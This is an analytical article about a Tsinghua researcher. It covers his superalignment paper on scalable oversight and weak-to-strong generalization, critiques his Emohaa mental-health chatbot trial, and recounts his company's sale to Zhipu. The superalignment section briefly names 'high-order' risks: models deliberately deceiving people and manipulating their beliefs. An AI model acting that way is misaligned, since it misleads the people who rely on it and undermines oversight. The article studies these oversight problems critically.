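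### The superalignment proposal

If raters already miss errors in the work of small models, they will do worse with models more capable than themselves. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research programme for aligning such models. It is a position paper and contains no experiments.

RLHF trains a model to maximise, on average,

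r(x, y) − β × D

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to question x, D measures how far the model has moved from its earlier version, and β sets the penalty for moving. The method assumes that r is correct. Huang and colleagues define superalignment as designing alignment methods for cases where r is wrong. In these cases, the task is too complex for experts to label reliably, the model is stronger than the experts, and the method has to learn from labels that contain errors. The method must also be scalable, meaning it can't depend on experts checking everything.

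They name three research problems.

**Weak-to-strong generalization** is the problem of improving a strong model with a weaker supervisor. OpenAI, which introduced the term superalignment, measured progress by the share of the performance gap between the two that training closed. For example, if the supervisor scored 60, and the strong model scored 70 when trained on the supervisor's labels and 80 when trained on perfect labels, training on the supervisor's labels would have closed half the gap. In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-4 learned from a GPT-2-level model and performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

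**Scalable oversight** is the problem of producing trustworthy feedback on work that people can't judge unaided. Developers can break a task into parts that a person can check, as Huang's group has done with competition programming. They can also have a model give feedback according to written principles, or have several models debate while a person picks the winner.

Evaluation is the problem of finding a superhuman model's faults. Fixed benchmarks such as SafetyBench lose value once their questions leak into training data, so Huang and colleagues want tests that models generate and that keep changing.

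#### The attacker, the critic and the learner

Their own proposal is a loop of three models. An attacker looks for questions that the learner answers badly, a critic explains what is wrong with the answers, and the learner improves. People check only a small share of the cases.

Suppose the learner has to write a program that counts the days between two dates, and it wrongly believes that every fourth year is a leap year. (The example is invented.)

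1. The attacker asks for a program that works for dates around 1900. Its training rewards questions that lead to poor answers, so it drifts towards awkward cases like this one.
2. The learner's program counts 29 February 1900, a day that never existed.
3. The critic explains that a century year is a leap year only if it divides by 400, so the total is one day too high.
4. The learner rewrites the program. Training then teaches it to prefer the new version to the old one, and the loop starts again.

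If the critic is also wrong about leap years, it approves the program, the learner is rewarded for its mistake, and the attacker gets no credit for finding it. Huang and colleagues allow all three to be versions of the same underlying model, which makes shared mistakes more likely. A human expert would catch this mistake only if it were in the small share of cases that people check.

Huang and colleagues have a partial answer. They list the critic's faithfulness as an open problem and acknowledge that critics hallucinate and may perform poorly on unfamiliar tasks. They also cite theoretical work that found that self-improvement depends on a model being better at checking answers than at producing them, and that combining several ways of checking helps. In the example, running the program against a calendar would expose the error regardless of the critic's judgment. That is probably why they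 expect the loop to work first in mathematics and programming. For general use, they write that it is "very difficult to make the pipeline work smoothly".

They also cite evidence that training models repeatedly on their own output makes that output less varied, and that fresh data slows this decline but does not stop it. None of this gives developers a way to detect when the critic and the learner are both wrong.

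Evidence from 2026 suggests that critics are still weak when they have nothing like a calendar to check against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error on that 60% is about ten points either way, so the model may have done little better than chance.

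A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side spent enough time or effort to form a considered opinion, and that people spent perhaps ten minutes on each proposal. More effort might well raise the model's score. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and it does not measure whether a critic repeats a learner's errors. Still, a critic that judges research this poorly could not be trusted to supervise it with little human help. The loop is a reasonable plan for work that a computer can check, but for other work it depends on a kind of critic that nobody has yet shown to exist.

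### Views on AI risk and the Singapore conference

The superalignment paper is also the fullest statement of Huang's views on AI risk, though he wrote it with four others. It warns that superhuman models "may pose severe threats to human society" and that more intelligent systems are harder to predict and control, especially in finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

Huang and colleagues separate "low-order" safety problems, such as bias or false information, from "high-order" ones, such as deliberate deception and the manipulation of people's beliefs. Low-order problems are visible in the text a model produces, while high-order ones may take long-term study to detect. By this division, most of the group's own tests cover low-order problems. The paper also lists unknown dangers in specialised fields, such as biological threats, and argues that alignment has to allow for differences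 in values between cultures and countries. It proposes only technical remedies, gives no probability of catastrophe and does not call for a pause in development.

Huang also took part in the 2025 Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). SCAI lists him only as a "Contributor", probably to the Singapore Consensus, the document on AI safety research priorities that came out of the meeting. The listing gives no details of his contribution and does not show that he signed the document or agreed with all of it.

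## Lingxin AI: the Emohaa trial, the products and the sale to Zhipu

Huang founded Lingxin AI in 2021 to sell the kind of chatbot his group had been building at Tsinghua. Its best-documented product is Emohaa, a Chinese chatbot for mental-health support, which the group and the company tested together in a randomised trial. In *A chatbot for mental health support*, Sabour, Zhang and colleagues (2023) concluded that Emohaa was "a practical and effective tool for reducing mental distress". Their 2022 preprint of the study, *Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, listed Lingxin AI as an affiliation for four of the eight authors, including Huang, so the team had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

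### How Emohaa works

Emohaa has two separate parts. The structured part uses cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which tries to relieve distress by changing the thoughts and habits that contribute to it. The user picks replies from a menu and does two kinds of exercise. The first describes a person in a difficult situation, such as a friend not answering their message (an invented example). The user chooses how that person should think about the situation, rates their own confidence in the choice, and then sees the recommended answer. The second guides the user step by step through a diary entry on one of more than 20 topics.

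In the open part, the user can type anything and a language model writes the reply. Sabour and colleagues trained the model on a Chinese translation of ESConv, the group's dataset of emotional support conversations, so it chooses a support strategy before it writes. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a later review of such systems, identifies it as EVA2.0, a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The model could take in only 128 words at a time, and users noticed that it forgot what they had told it earlier.

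A separate program checks each message for signs of suicidal thoughts. If it finds any, Emohaa gives the user contact details for professional help.

### The trial

Sabour and colleagues recruited adults in mainland China through online posters, which coworkers and friends shared on social media. They randomly assigned 301 people to three groups. One group had only the structured exercises, another had the exercises and the open chat, and a control group waited a month for a mindfulness course. The team then removed 38 people who had not completed the first questionnaires and 16 whose answers suggested a risk of suicide, and referred those 16 for professional help. That left 72 people with only the exercises, 70 with both parts and 105 in the control group.

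The trial probably lasted three weeks. Sabour and colleagues give 21 days in their description of the method, but later in the paper they give two weeks. Tsinghua University also gives two weeks in its feature on Huang's work. The review's figure of eight weeks matches neither duration.

Before and after the trial, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, insomnia, and positive and negative emotion. The published paper describes them as moderately depressed and anxious on average, but this looks like a scoring mistake. The team scored each item from 1 to 4 instead of the usual 0 to 3. With the usual scoring, the average depression score would be about 7 out of 27, which counts as mild, rather than 16. The preprint also called it mild.

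Only 134 of the 247 people answered the final questionnaires. The group given both parts had the most to do and the highest dropout. In that group, 31 of 70 people finished, compared with 38 of the 72 given only the exercises and 65 of the 105 in the control group.

#### Results

The preprint covered only the 134 people who finished the trial. The published version added an analysis of all 247 participants, which is the fairer test because people who find a chatbot useless are more likely to drop out. For those who dropped out, the team carried the first score forward, which assumes they had not changed.

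The table shows the average change in each group's score, with all 247 people included. A minus sign means improvement. The effect size, eta squared, is roughly the share of the variation in people's changes that their group accounts for.

| Measure | Exercises only | Exercises and open chat | Control | Effect size, all 247 | Effect size, 134 who finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −1.2 | −1.5 | +1.0 | 0.050 | 0.23 |
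| Anxiety | −2.0 | −2.2 | −1.4 | 0.006 | 0.16 |
| Negative emotion | −2.3 | −2.2 | +1.6 | 0.048 | 0.16 |
| Insomnia | −1.9 | −0.7 | +0.4 | 0.024 | 0.05 |

When the analysis includes all participants, the effects shrink from large or moderate to small, and the effect on anxiety is no longer statistically significant. Positive emotion did not improve significantly more in the Emohaa groups than in the control group in either analysis. Tsinghua's feature, which relied on the preprint, still lists anxiety among the symptoms Emohaa reduced.

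The two Emohaa groups did not differ significantly on any measure at the end of the trial. The open chat, which came out of Huang's research on dialogue, added no measurable benefit to the scripted exercises. Participants also used it much less than the team had asked, averaging seven sessions instead of chatting every day. An early check found that three of 34 had sent the same message repeatedly to meet the requirement.

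#### How far the figures can be trusted

Some of the published averages do not fit the method that Sabour and colleagues describe. In the control group, anxiety fell by an average of 0.19 points among the 65 people who finished. If the other 40 count as unchanged, the average fall for all 105 should be about 0.1 points, but the published figure is 1.4. Similarly, the control group's negative emotion score should have risen by about 0.1 points, but the published rise is 1.6. That unexplained rise accounts for a large part of the apparent benefit. The depression figures fit the method much better, so they are the most believable of the four.

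The team also seems to have misread a missing-data test, which checked whether participants had dropped out purely by chance. They took a highly significant result (p < 0.001) as confirmation that the participants had, but in the standard version of that test, a significant result indicates that dropout was not purely by chance. A separate comparison found no significant differences at the start between the people who stayed and those who left. This is somewhat reassuring, but it cannot show whether the people who left were getting worse.

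Even the depression result has other possible explanations. The Emohaa groups began with slightly higher scores than the control group, and high scores tend to fall without treatment. Staff checked on the Emohaa users every three days and followed up with those who fell behind, while the control group waited. Staff attention, keeping a diary and expecting to feel better could each have produced a gap of about two points. A comparison with an ordinary diary app would have helped to separate these from the effect of the chatbot.

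#### The follow-up

Three weeks after the trial, 43 of the 142 Emohaa users answered the questionnaires again, including 16 who had used the exercises alone and 27 who had used both parts. Insomnia had returned to its starting level in the first group but had kept improving in the second. Huang suggested to Tsinghua University that free conversation may help people process their emotions and so relieve distress for longer.

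This is the trial's only evidence that the open chat helped, and it is weak. Seven in ten users did not reply, and the control group could no longer serve as a comparison because its members might by then have begun other treatment. Insomnia was also the only one of five measures to show a difference in the published analysis, and a single difference among five measures can easily arise by chance. Sabour and colleagues wrote that the follow-up was too small to show that the open chat was better.

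Of the 31 users who rated the chat, 24 considered it a suitable chatting partner and 18 felt heard, but 10 complained of rigid conversations and 8 of irrelevant replies. All 31 had stayed to the end, so the ratings leave out people who dropped out.

The trial suggests that mildly distressed people who use Emohaa for a few weeks may report slightly less depression than people on a waiting list. It was too short and too small to show that Emohaa treats mental illness or prevents suicide, especially since the team excluded people at risk. A much better language model might produce different results, since the one in the trial was small even for 2023.

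### Huang's cautions about emotional chatbots

Huang was more cautious in the Tsinghua feature than the paper's conclusion might suggest. He expected chatbots to make support cheaper and easier to find, but thought people should use them only with human supervision for now. He also stressed the need to analyse users' behaviour for early signs of depression and suicidal thoughts, so that a chatbot can flag a serious problem.

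Emohaa partly met these conditions during the trial. It had the program for detecting suicidal thoughts, and according to the review, human moderators monitored the conversations and looked at flagged messages. Sabour and colleagues say staff read the chats to check their quality and to catch people who were not taking part properly. They do not report how many suicidal messages the program caught or missed, the most important figure for safety. Staff can also monitor the chats of a few dozen volunteers much more easily than those of a public service.

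Huang also worried about dependence. He did not want users to treat his chatbots as their best friends, and hoped they would help people identify their problems, find solutions and get on better with others. He acknowledged that it was not yet clear how to monitor this. The trial did not measure it, as none of the questionnaires covered loneliness, time spent with other people or reluctance to stop using Emohaa.

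### Founding, investors and products

Huang and another Tsinghua researcher, whom the university's feature does not name, founded Beijing Lingxin Intelligent Technology on 19 November 2021. According to TechNode, Zhipu invested in both the company's first "angel" round in 2021 and its pre-A round in 2023, a small round that comes before a start-up's first major one.

In February 2023, Yang (2023) reported in *Lingxin Intelligence Completes the PreA round of Financing* that SEE Fund had led the pre-A round and that existing shareholders had also contributed. The article gives no amount and mostly repeats the company's account of itself. Lingxin AI described its technology as a "super-anthropomorphic large-scale model", meaning a language model that customers could set up with a chosen personality, style and body of knowledge. It also claimed that its core team came from Tsinghua, Carnegie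 Mellon University, Google and similar institutions.

The company's first product, AI Utopia, launched in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT. Users could type a short description of a character and then talk to it. Lingxin AI also said it had worked with Haoxinqing, a Chinese mental-health platform, to build what it called China's first AI "digital human" for psychological companionship, based on Emohaa. It said it was working on a dashboard voice assistant with the luxury car brand Beyonca. The company gave no user numbers or sales figures with any of these claims.

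In August 2023 invited users began testing Echo, a language model that the company had developed with the CoAI group. The company said Echo would offer empathy and companionship.

These products are hard to reconcile with Huang's views on dependence. Emohaa's exercises have a purpose outside the conversation, and a user who recovers can stop. A companion has no end point, and a company that sells one usually earns more the longer people keep talking. Lingxin AI's stated vision was for AI companions to "enter all corners of human life". Huang may have believed that a well-designed companion could send people back to their friends, but the company published no evidence that its companions did so.

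### The sale to Zhipu

Zhipu, which already held 5.02% of Lingxin AI, bought the other 94.98% on 7 September 2023 for RMB73.0 million in cash (about $10 million), according to its accounts. The Chinese business outlet 36Kr reported the full acquisition on 22 September, and TechNode relayed the report in English.

When the deal closed, an industry insider put Lingxin AI's value at "hundreds of millions of yuan". Zhipu paid far less than that, RMB73.0 million for 94.98%, which values the whole company at about RMB77 million. The insider's figure may have come from the last funding round. Zhipu valued its own earlier stake at RMB10.9 million, which would make the whole company worth about RMB217 million, and it often valued unlisted companies by their latest round. If that figure does reflect the last round, Zhipu bought the company at little more than a third of the value investors had given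 it a few months before. Part of the difference could arise because investors' shares often carry extra rights that make them worth more than a founder's.

Lingxin AI was still a very small business. Between the purchase and the end of 2023, it contributed RMB307,000 to Zhipu's revenue and lost RMB5.9 million. It had RMB8.9 million in cash when Zhipu bought it, enough for about six months at that rate of loss. Its most valuable identifiable assets were intangible assets valued at RMB36.8 million, a category that includes software and other technology.

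Zhipu said it bought Lingxin to expand its share of the Chinese AI market. Lingxin had so little revenue that Zhipu probably wanted its technology and the people who had built it. The sale also meant Huang's company no longer had to compete on its own in training large language models, which is expensive. Zhipu spent RMB529 million on research and development in 2023 alone.

### Ties to Zhipu and Jie Tang

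Huang already had ties to Zhipu when it bought Lingxin. Jie Tang, who has co-written many papers with Huang, is a professor in Huang's department and Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, according to *挤爆了！智谱创始人唐杰清华开课首日座无虚席*, a Wallstreetcn news item about the first day of Tang's machine-learning course. Tang started Zhipu in 2019 to turn his laboratory's research into products, and he is one of the people who jointly control the company.

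Given the closeness, it is reasonable to ask whether the price was fair. The figures don't suggest that Zhipu overpaid to help a colleague, and if anything the price looks low.

Huang kept no direct stake in Lingxin AI, because Zhipu has owned all of it since the sale. Zhipu paid in cash, not shares. Huang is not among Zhipu's controlling shareholders, and on Glyph, the 2025 project with Zhipu, he listed only his Tsinghua group as his affiliation. He could still have a small shareholding in Zhipu or an advisory role there, but there is no public sign of either.

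In December 2025 Lingxin AI was still a legal entity, wholly owned by Zhipu and broadly tasked with providing "large model-related services". By mid-2025 Zhipu had not written down any of the RMB39.4 million of goodwill from the purchase (the part of the price above the value of the identifiable assets). This suggests Zhipu still expected to earn something from the business, though not necessarily from the original products.

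On 16 January 2025 the US government put Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to them. Zhipu already owned Lingxin AI, which may be one of the nine. Zhipu later went public in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology, with trading due to start on 8 January 2026, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices*.

It is unclear whether Emohaa, AI Utopia or Echo was still running in 2026. Emohaa was open to the public on WeChat when the trial paper came out in 2023. Companionship does not seem to be a priority for the parent company. Tang told his students that the contest over chat was largely finished and that the work for 2026 was to build models that remember, improve themselves and complete long tasks.
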